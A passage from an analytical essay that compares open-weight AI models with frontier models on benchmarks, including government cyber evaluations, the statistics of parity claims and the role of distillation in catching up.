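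DeepSeek's own conclusion was more modest than that. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says the model's reasoning falls marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimates that it trails the frontier by three to six months. On agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, DeepSeek considered it slightly worse than the leading closed models. In DeepSeek's in-house tests, it performed better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Opus 4.5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reads this as an admission of a lag of about half a year. The "two months" figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's benchmark results. DeepSeek's and CAISI's stated estimates are therefore two to five months apart, not six.

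CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains and committed to the list in advance, so it couldn't drop a test after seeing the result. It ran DeepSeek with the developer's recommended settings and first reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond to check the set-up. The results, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek minus Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
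| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 | −17 |
| PortBench | software | 78 | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | cyber security | 71 | 46 | 32 | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software | 81 | 79 | 74 | −5 |
| GPQA Diamond | science | 96 | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | maths | 96 | 95 | 96 | +1 |
| FrontierScience | science | 79 | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| SMT 2025 | maths | 99 | 94 | 96 | +2 |
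| OTIS-AIME 2025 | maths | 100 | 92 | 97 | +5 |

DeepSeek matches Opus 4.6 on average across the last six benchmarks but does badly on the first three. CAISI points out that DeepSeek's report includes none of those three, though that doesn't mean DeepSeek hid them. It couldn't have run PortBench, for example, because CAISI keeps that test private.

CAISI gives each domain equal weight, which makes those three tests count for more. The single abstract reasoning test, for example, counts as much as the three maths tests together. On the combined scale, Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek by 199 points, with 95% margins of 27 points on its own score and 28 on DeepSeek's. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between 160 and 238 points, which gives Opus 4.6 about 2.5 to 3.9 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. That rules out parity on CAISI's scale, though one of the three decisive results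 is less certain because CAISI ran only some of the cyber tasks on DeepSeek and estimated the 32% from them.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai made the narrower claim that GLM-5.2 falls between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks when the models use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which is about six months older. Both can be true, because Z.ai's claim is about coding, while CAISI's result averages over software, science, maths and cyber security.

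The coding results are the fair test of Z.ai's claim, and they count against it. GLM-5.2 failed the equivalence test against Opus 4.8 on both coding benchmarks. On PortBench, it scored 42%, well below the 60% that Opus 4.6, two versions older than Opus 4.8, had scored in May. CAISI gave the models equal token budgets, which is close to Z.ai's condition but not identical, because a model can finish a task long before its budget runs out. CAISI accepted Z.ai's other claim, that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding at its release.

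CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on three American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so that they would refuse fewer tasks. This is reasonable when measuring what developers can build, but customers use the models with safeguards on and would see a smaller gap wherever those safeguards block work. The safeguards probably matter much more for cyber tasks than for PortBench.

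### Kimi K3's table of 35 results

Moonshot's launch table for Kimi K3 has 35 rows, and K3 is ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 of them:

| Category | Rows | K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 |
| Agentic tasks | 12 | 9 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 |

Five tests appear in two rows, once with tools and once without, so the table covers 30 different tests. K3 beats Opus 4.8 on 26 of them. Three of the 30 are Moonshot's own, and K3 is ahead on all three. Without those, K3 is ahead on 23 of 27.

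That is still a large majority, but it depends on which subjects the table covers. scaling01 points out that vision and agentic tasks make up 24 of the 35 rows, and that the table has no cyber security, biology or long-context tests and no serious maths. K3 loses two of the three reasoning and knowledge rows, both from Humanity's Last Exam. If each category counted equally, K3's share of wins would fall from 86% to 77%.

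The models also worked under different conditions. Moonshot ran some of them in its own harness, some in Anthropic's and some in OpenAI's, and took other scores from public leaderboards. The choice of harness seems to have made little difference to K3. A longer table on the model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, shows that on Moonshot's in-house coding test K3 scored 72.9% in Moonshot's harness and 73.7% in Anthropic's.

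Refusals had a bigger effect on K3's rivals. When Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request in Anthropic's harness, the harness passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8. This happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs. K3 scored 42 on the test and Fable 5 scored 35. Moonshot discloses the switch to Opus 4.8 and accepts that it may have lowered Fable's score. K3's win is therefore weak evidence that K3 is better at programming, though it is fair evidence about the product customers can buy.

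The longer table also shows how easily the number of wins can change. In the launch table, K3 trailed Opus 4.8 on two agentic tests, Toolathlon and APEX-Agents. In the later table, K3 leads on both, with scores 3.3 and 3.4 points higher than in the launch table. Twelve of K3's 30 original leads over Opus 4.8 were smaller than 3.3 points. Counting wins gives these the same weight as its lead of almost 15 points on FrontierSWE, another coding test.

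Moonshot's ranking held up fairly well when others tested the model. The Decoder notes that Artificial Analysis also put K3 behind Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and about level with Opus 4.8. On a test of factual knowledge in the same results, K3 got 46% right, up from 33% for its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%, a weakness that doesn't show up in an accuracy score.

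How far K3 was behind depends heavily on the scale used. scaling01 compared it with the American models just above and below it on the Artificial Analysis index and got a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, against the 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI mentioned earlier. K3 matched recent American models on everyday coding and office work, but there is much less evidence that it matched them in general.

### Why the gap is wider on private tests

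CAISI's results for DeepSeek fit a broader pattern. In 2026, open-weight models were about four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. These figures come from applying the threshold clock to about 110 score levels. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

The difference probably has several causes. The obvious one to suspect is *contamination*, where the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. If follower developers filter their data less carefully, their models will do better on published questions than on new ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for contamination with two maths tests. They used models' scores on the older test, MATH-500, to predict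 their scores on AIME 2025, a competition held in February 2025. If contamination mattered, models released after the competition should have beaten the prediction. Among 90 models, the later ones beat it slightly, but the result wasn't significant (p = 0.15), and Zhang and colleagues say that modest contamination remains possible. They also didn't compare followers with leaders, so they could have missed a difference between the two.

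A developer can also train for a test without seeing its questions, by practising on thousands of similar tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American leaders do, because they want to be seen as close behind the best models. He says American companies pay huge sums for new training environments, which followers buy later at a steep discount. He expects the followers to keep up on a public benchmark as long as someone can build an environment that resembles it. Such practice produces real skill, though it may be narrow. Lambert also thinks it would be naive to attribute the followers' success to overfitting alone, because their models do unexpectedly well on countless obscure tests too.

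Selective reporting may also play a part. If a follower is truly two points behind on each of 30 tests, and the measured differences have a standard error of three points, it will come out ahead on seven or eight tests by luck, by an average of 1.8 points. The developer could fill a launch table with those wins without inventing any numbers. Selective reporting can't happen when one outsider runs every model and publishes all the results, but several of the nine public benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K (older tests of knowledge and maths), rely partly on scores that developers reported themselves.

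Some of the difference may come from the private tests. Testers often run open-weight models on outside hosts that promise not to keep the questions. These hosts can lower a model's score, though CAISI avoided them. Leading companies may also have had some exposure to the tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and closed models receive ARC-AGI questions through their owners' services. Any benefit from this would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is.

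Private and public benchmarks also tend to test different skills. All the benchmarks classed as reasoning tests in the comparison of 17 were private, so a weakness in reasoning would look like a weakness on private tests. CAISI's older evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model Moonshot released in November 2025, suggests that the skill being tested matters a good deal. The model scored within about half a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and slightly higher than GPT-5 on a school maths competition. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The questions on all these tests were public, so secrecy can't explain why the gap was so much larger on Cybench.

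The most plausible explanation is a mixture of practice for well-known tests and real weakness on long or unfamiliar tasks. Contamination may also contribute, but there is little direct evidence for it. When judging a claim of parity, it is safer to assume that the model is some months further behind on fresh problems than on public benchmarks.

### Can CAISI be trusted?

CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win. In its September 2025 press release on an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The release also describes the centre as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

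Such an interest is a good reason to check the numbers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. CAISI publishes scores for each benchmark, including those that favour the Chinese models. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs. In July it reported a lag of about six months for GLM-5.2, shorter than the eight months it had found in May. DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of up to six months.

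The secrecy of the tests is a more serious problem. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench or check it for mistakes, and few can see ARC-AGI-2's semi-private questions. Without these two benchmarks, Opus 4.6's average lead over DeepSeek shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.4, so most of the lead depends on tests that readers have to take on trust. Publishing the questions now would let developers train on them, so it would be better for CAISI to let an outside group inspect them in confidence, or to publish each set after replacing it. In the meantime, the results are easier to trust because the ARC Prize Foundation, which isn't part of the government, built ARC-AGI-2, and because DeepSeek also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose tasks are public.

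The Decoder also objects that CAISI's chart shows the gap between the countries widening, while the gap on the Artificial Analysis index has stayed roughly constant. Both can be true because CAISI's scale has no upper limit, while the index stops at 100 and so compresses differences near the top. The two also use different tests. By scaling01's count, agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index. In its text, CAISI says only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, not that the lag in months is growing. The steadier gap on the index is a reason to doubt that China is falling further behind, but it doesn't undermine CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Opus 4.6.

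### Small teams that claimed to match the frontier

Claims by small teams need even more care, because hundreds of teams train models and people hear mainly about the most impressive results. Suppose 100 teams have each built a model that is truly five points worse than a frontier model on some test, and the measured difference has a standard error of three points. About five of the teams will appear to have beaten the frontier model by chance.

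Reflection 70B was a well-known failure. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the writing start-up HyperWrite, announced it as the best open model in the world and a rival to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. He had made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. When Artificial Analysis tested the published weights, they scored lower than Llama 3.1 70B itself. Shumer then offered access to a private version, which scored better, but the testers could not tell which model was answering them. His partner at the data company Glaive later admitted that a bug in the evaluation code had raised some of the original scores.

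K2 Think was released in September 2025 by a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42. The model was small, with 32 billion parameters, but its backers were well funded. Its developers claimed that it equalled much larger open models at maths. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that about half the problems in one of its main maths tests were also in its training data. K2 Think had also produced three answers to each question and submitted the best, while its rivals had one attempt. The comparison therefore couldn't support the claim, although the model was capable for its size.

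The claim for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the start-up Sapient Intelligence published in 2025, held up better. The model had only 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical large language model. Sapient reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, which was higher than the score of OpenAI's o3-mini. The ARC Prize Foundation reran the model on hidden puzzles and got 32%, lower than the claim but still remarkable for such a small model. The Foundation also found that an ordinary network of the same size did nearly as well, so the new design that gave the model its name contributed little to the score. Matching a large model on this one test did not bring Sapient's small team any closer to it in general, because their model was trained for these puzzles and a few similar tasks and couldn't write a program or answer a question in English.

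### How to check a claim

Someone with access to both models can check a claim of parity in six steps:

1. **Write the claim down.** Name the frontier model, its version and effort setting, the kind of task and the margin before running anything. "As good as Claude" is too vague to test.
2. **Rerun a published result.** Use the developer's recommended settings and try to reproduce one or two of its scores. If they don't match, find out why before going on, because the cause may be a faulty set-up.
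3. **Use fresh questions.** Write new ones of the same kind and difficulty, or find some that appeared after both models came out, and see how far each model's score falls. If the follower drops ten points and the leader two, the follower had probably practised for the old test. But this comparison involves four noisy scores. With 200 questions in each test and scores around 80%, the difference of eight points is only 1.4 standard errors, so it takes nearer 1,000 questions to be convincing.
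4. **Vary the harness.** Run both models in at least two, including each developer's own. If the follower keeps up only in its own harness, the claim is about a product and not about the model. Count refusals and fallbacks separately from wrong answers.
5. **Inspect the worst tasks.** List the tasks that the leader solved and the follower didn't, and read what the follower did on each. If a tool crashed or time ran out, fix the problem and run the task again. If the failures have a common cause, it may tell a user more than the average does. Lambert, for example, finds that open models lose their way in long sessions and need a fresh start more often than Claude does.
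6. **Report one of three results.** Either the follower matches within the margin, or it is behind by more than the margin, or the test can't decide. With 200 questions, a margin of five points and no question-by-question comparison, two models that are truly equal and get 75% right will come out as undecided about two times in three.

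## Why the lag differs from one capability to another

A single lag for a whole model is an average over many skills, and few decisions depend on that average. A hospital protecting its network needs to know about cyber skills, while a firm building a repair assistant needs to know how well models read pictures. CAISI's July results for GLM-5.2 show how far apart the fields can be. These are averages of its tests in each field, in per cent:

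| Field | Tests | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | 2 | 30 | 61 | 31 |
| Software | 2 | 59 | 85 | 26 |
| Science | 2 | 83 | 88 | 5 |
| Maths | 3 | 97 | 97 | 0 |

The field with the widest gap in scores doesn't have the longest lag. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model six months older, but similar in cyber security to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Closed frontier models had improved so fast in cyber security that spring that a four-month lag could leave a follower 31 points behind. In maths, both models score so close to the ceiling that these tests can't measure a lag.

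### The British study of cyber skills

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of frontier models since 2023. Its first public estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), used two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person without security training, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The second kind was the *cyber range*, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs at it. AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results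 and counted the months between the two releases:

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | like Opus 4.6, 4 months older | like Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | like Opus 4.5, 5 months older | worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI's headline figure of a four to seven month lag comes from GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't the best closed model of its time, so DeepSeek's lag there was more than seven months.

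AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence, because it has only a few of them and can't tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going. The short tasks also have a weakness, because only eight are at expert level and each one is worth 12.5 points of a model's score at that level.

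AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. It doesn't claim that the narrowing will continue, and warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

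AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. Its earlier figures support that warning. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, while AISI's cyber tests in 2025 gave a gap of six to ten months.

### How much each model may spend

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but at list prices a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price of one Opus run would therefore pay for about 70 DeepSeek runs.

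Giving a model more tokens can improve its results as much as months of progress. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured cyber time horizons with 291 tasks and the help of ten professional security experts. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget lengthened the horizon as much as about ten months of progress would. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months, or one doubling.

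A cheap open model may not reach the frontier even with more tokens. The Lyptus figures for the larger budget are for a closed model, and a model that stalls at step 11 may stay there however many tokens it gets. But the lag can be shorter when models are compared at equal cost instead of equal tokens, and the lag at equal cost is the one that matters to an attacker with a fixed sum of money.

### Kimi K3: far behind in points, less so in months

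AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. One of their tests was ExploitBench, built at Carnegie Mellon University from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. It gives credit for each stage a model reaches toward a complete attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading US models 76.2% on average.

UK AISI and CAISI report that K3 reached the final stage on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models reached it on 20. K3's overall score was still more than two fifths of the leaders' score, because it earned credit for earlier stages. K3 is therefore further behind at completing attacks than its overall score suggests.

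On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven. One success in ten is weak evidence because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The 44-point gap in July was compatible with a lag of roughly three to five months. Mythos Preview, launched 100 days before K3, had scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own tests, so K3's lag on this benchmark was at least 3.3 months. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged comparable to Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag was probably no more than about five months.

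That estimate, like K3's overall cyber score, depends on a single benchmark. GLM-5.2's result on it rose from 21.4% in CAISI's July report to 24.4% in the joint test. The increase is more than three times CAISI's stated error, so something in the set-up probably changed. The increase is also more than a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

The Decoder suggests that K3 is weaker here because it may have learned from Claude's answers, which contain little advanced attack work.

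### GLM-5.3: four months behind, or seven

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and estimates of how far it lags in cyber capabilities disagree. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own results. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it scored below both.

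Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3's success rate was 1.5 percentage points lower, with a 90% interval from 5.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher if the attempts are independent. They probably aren't, because the models made about ten attempts at each of 41 flaws, so the real interval is probably wider. A five-point deficit would be serious, since Mythos Preview succeeds only 14% of the time. The result therefore doesn't establish that the two models are equal on this test, though they may be.

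CAISI estimated a lag of around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI is a version of its capabilities index built from cyber tests alone. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this index and matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Different tests could explain the disagreement. The sawtooth could too, because the lag is about two months longer when measured to mid-October instead of to GLM-5.3's release.

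The security firm Irregular tested models on scenarios that require coordinating several dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once, a record for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed nine of 10 and 12 of 12, though on different sets of scenarios. The pattern resembles AISI's, with the follower nearly level on single tasks and well behind on long sequences.

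Even the single-task scores may be too generous. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws in open-source code, code it had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers published flaws will do better on a test made of known flaws than on new software. Closed models may also rely on memory, so this is stronger evidence that the scores are unreliable than that the lag is longer.

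### Pictures, puzzles, code and maths

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a test of spatial reasoning based on flat-pack furniture. Its staff assembled three IKEA products with deliberate mistakes and took 60 photographs as they went. Given a photograph, the official manual, a zoom tool and a way to run Python code, the model must identify which step went wrong and how. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, lists scores of 80% for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5, the leader in November 2025. Kimi K3 was about seven months behind on this test, compared with about 4.4 months on general capability.

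This comparison is cleaner than most because both lags are for the same model, but it is still imprecise. A score near 50% on 60 photographs has a standard error of about 6.5 points, and the frontier gained about five points a month, so the seven-month figure could easily be wrong by two months. Epoch AI itself cautions, in a passage quoted by Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini*, that results from three pieces of furniture are weak evidence about other physical tasks.

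DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 don't accept images, so their lag on this test can't be measured. An index made only of text tests would give them a respectable score, even though they can't examine a photo of a broken washing machine.

The lag is also long for abstract reasoning. A comment under *how far behind are open models* points out that Grok 4, from July 2025, outperformed Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The commenter puts the lag at ten months, but the release dates show only that it was at least six.

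Here are these results beside some from earlier sections:

| Test | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Artificial Analysis | best open models, 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| Rewriting programs, PortBench | GLM-5.2 | at least 4 months |
| School maths | GLM-5.2 | too small to measure |
| Very hard maths, FrontierMath | Kimi K3 | at least 7 months |
| Abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 | Kimi K2.5 | at least 6 months |
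| Furniture photographs | Kimi K3 | about 7 months |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The rows come from different testers, models and months, so a difference of a month or two between them means little. Coding and maths each appear twice with very different lags, which suggests that the kind of task matters at least as much as the subject. Followers are closest to the frontier on short problems with answers that a computer can check, and further behind on long jobs, pictures and unfamiliar puzzles.

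The same pattern appeared earlier, in CAISI's autumn 2025 evaluation. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that the best US model solved 20–80% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, but did only slightly better in maths and about equally well on science questions. Easy maths tests may explain some of that contrast.

Epoch AI's figure for the cyber lag, six to seven months, also looks less unusual if it is based on best-estimate scores. It should then be compared with Epoch's six-month figure for general capability rather than its four-month one.

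### A level that doesn't move

A *relative lag* is how far a follower is behind the leader, while an *absolute threshold* is a fixed level at which a model becomes useful or dangerous for some purpose. A follower that stays seven months behind the frontier still passes every threshold the frontier has passed, seven months later.

Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes an attacker who gave vague instructions to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and let them do much of the technical work. Neither was a frontier model any longer, and Risky Biz thinks that Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines, would now do as well. That would mean open models have already passed the threshold for ordinary hacking of this kind. Models behind the frontier can also be good enough for useful work. The commenter who wrote about Grok 4 has access to Opus 4.6 but sometimes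 programs with a small Qwen model instead, because having to supervise it more closely leads to a better understanding of the code.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more worrying result from October 2026. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases before users had received the security fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Users who haven't received the fixes are vulnerable to such attacks no matter how far GPT-6 Astra is ahead of GLM-5.3.

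A threshold also depends on how reliable the model has to be. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is one in ten, somebody who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success. Real networks are harder, because The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A failed attempt on a real company could alert its staff and make later attempts fail too.

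### Working out the date

The date on which a follower will pass a threshold is the date on which the frontier passed it, plus the lag:

1. Write the threshold as a test result, such as "builds complete attacks on ExploitBench as often as Mythos Preview".
2. Find the date on which the first closed model reached it.
3. Add the low and high ends of the lag for that field, not the overall lag.
4. When an open model appears to have passed, run the same test on it.

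Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Three ranges for the cyber lag give these dates for an open-weight equivalent:

| Lag | Source | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 7 November 2026 |
| 5 to 7 months | AISI official, June 2026 | 7 September 2026 | 7 November 2026 |
| 6 to 10 months | AISI's tests of 2025 models | 7 October 2026 | 7 February 2027 |

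The official in the second row is Andrew Strait, quoted by Figueiredo (2026) in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Other forecasts were slower. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that most assessments put China slightly less than a year from developing such models, if it didn't have them already.

GLM-5.3 arrived in August, at the early end of the first range. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and argues for restricting such models, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. By the ExploitBench criterion, GLM-5.3 reached the threshold in August or came very close. If the threshold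 had been the leading closed models' success rate on Irregular's long scenarios, GLM-5.3 would still have been far below it in October.

The calculation assumes that the next gap will last about as long as earlier ones. That assumption is weakest just after the frontier jumps, because the earlier gaps were all at lower levels and the follower may need longer to catch up. In this case the follower caught up earlier than calculated, but one case is limited evidence.

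A threshold for harm can also rise while the follower is approaching it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Once a flaw is repaired, a later open model can't exploit it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a flood of critical disclosures in October, which suggests that much of this work was still unfinished two months after GLM-5.3 came out. A six-month repair programme that began on 7 April would have ended on 7 October, which is within AISI's range but two months after the earliest date in that range.

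## How much of the catch-up depends on the frontier's own models

A follower that is six months behind may have made its own discoveries, or it may have learned much of what it knows from the leader's models. The lag is the same either way, but the follower's prospects aren't. Suppose Alder stops improving its models, or blocks Birch from using them:

| How Birch keeps up | If Alder stops improving | If Alder blocks access |
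|---|---|---|
| Makes its own discoveries | Birch can pass Alder | nothing changes |
| Copies methods that Alder published or leaked | Birch can draw level, then needs new ideas or more computing power | little changes |
| Trains on the answers of Alder's models | Birch approaches Alder's level, then slows down | Birch keeps what it has learned but needs another teacher |
| Builds software around Alder's model | Birch gains only what better software can add | Birch's product stops working |

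Birch can pass Alder without help only through its own discoveries. Real developers combine these routes. DeepSeek invented two techniques that other developers have adopted, one that saves memory on long texts and one that reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of training on Claude's answers.

### Can efficiency make up for a tenth of the computing power?

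In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether developers with about a tenth of the frontier's computing power can compete by using it more efficiently. Many followers are in that position. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Ho points out that a more efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because if both can use it, the leader still has ten times the computing power.

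He doubts that followers will find better methods faster than leaders do. A chip shortage pushes a developer to be efficient, and a failed gamble wastes less on a small training run. But testing ideas also takes computing power, and some inventions save more on larger runs. Leaders also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of computing power, produced most of the inventions behind today's language models.

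Copying is a more promising route, and it has worked for a small team. In late 2020, AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won a protein-prediction contest. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. RoseTTAFold still scored lower on proteins from that contest, 80.3% against 90.2%, but Ho estimates that it took about half as much computing power to train.

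Ho doesn't think copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. A follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works. Leaders can also copy followers, most easily when the followers publish their models.

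That leaves training on the frontier's outputs, which Ho considers the most compelling explanation of how followers keep up.

### What a model learns from a stronger one

People usually call this *distillation*. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that it means prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. Strictly, the word refers to a method in which the student model learns from all the probabilities the teacher model assigns to possible next words, but outsiders can rarely get those probabilities.

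In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style, but on tests of knowledge and coding they had hardly improved on their base models, except on tasks that the training answers covered well. Using a better base model helped more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

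Later work showed that a student can learn real skills if the teacher writes out its reasoning and the student is strong enough to follow it. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a set of open models on 800,000 examples prepared mostly with its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI lists the scores of R1 and four of its students, all based on Alibaba's Qwen models, in per cent:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
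|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

*Active* parameters are the ones a model uses for each word-piece. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student here is about a twentieth of its size.

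DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, without R1's answers. That version scored 47% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled one, so distillation had enabled the student to solve problems that reinforcement learning alone had not. But the 2023 warning about base models still applies. From the largest student to the smallest, scores fall by 10 points on MATH and by 44 on the harder AIME problems.

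A footnote in Ho's essay says that these students learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on written examples. That makes the experiment more relevant to outsiders, who also get only text. Unlike R1's students, though, outsiders can't see most of the reasoning of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because the companies hide it.

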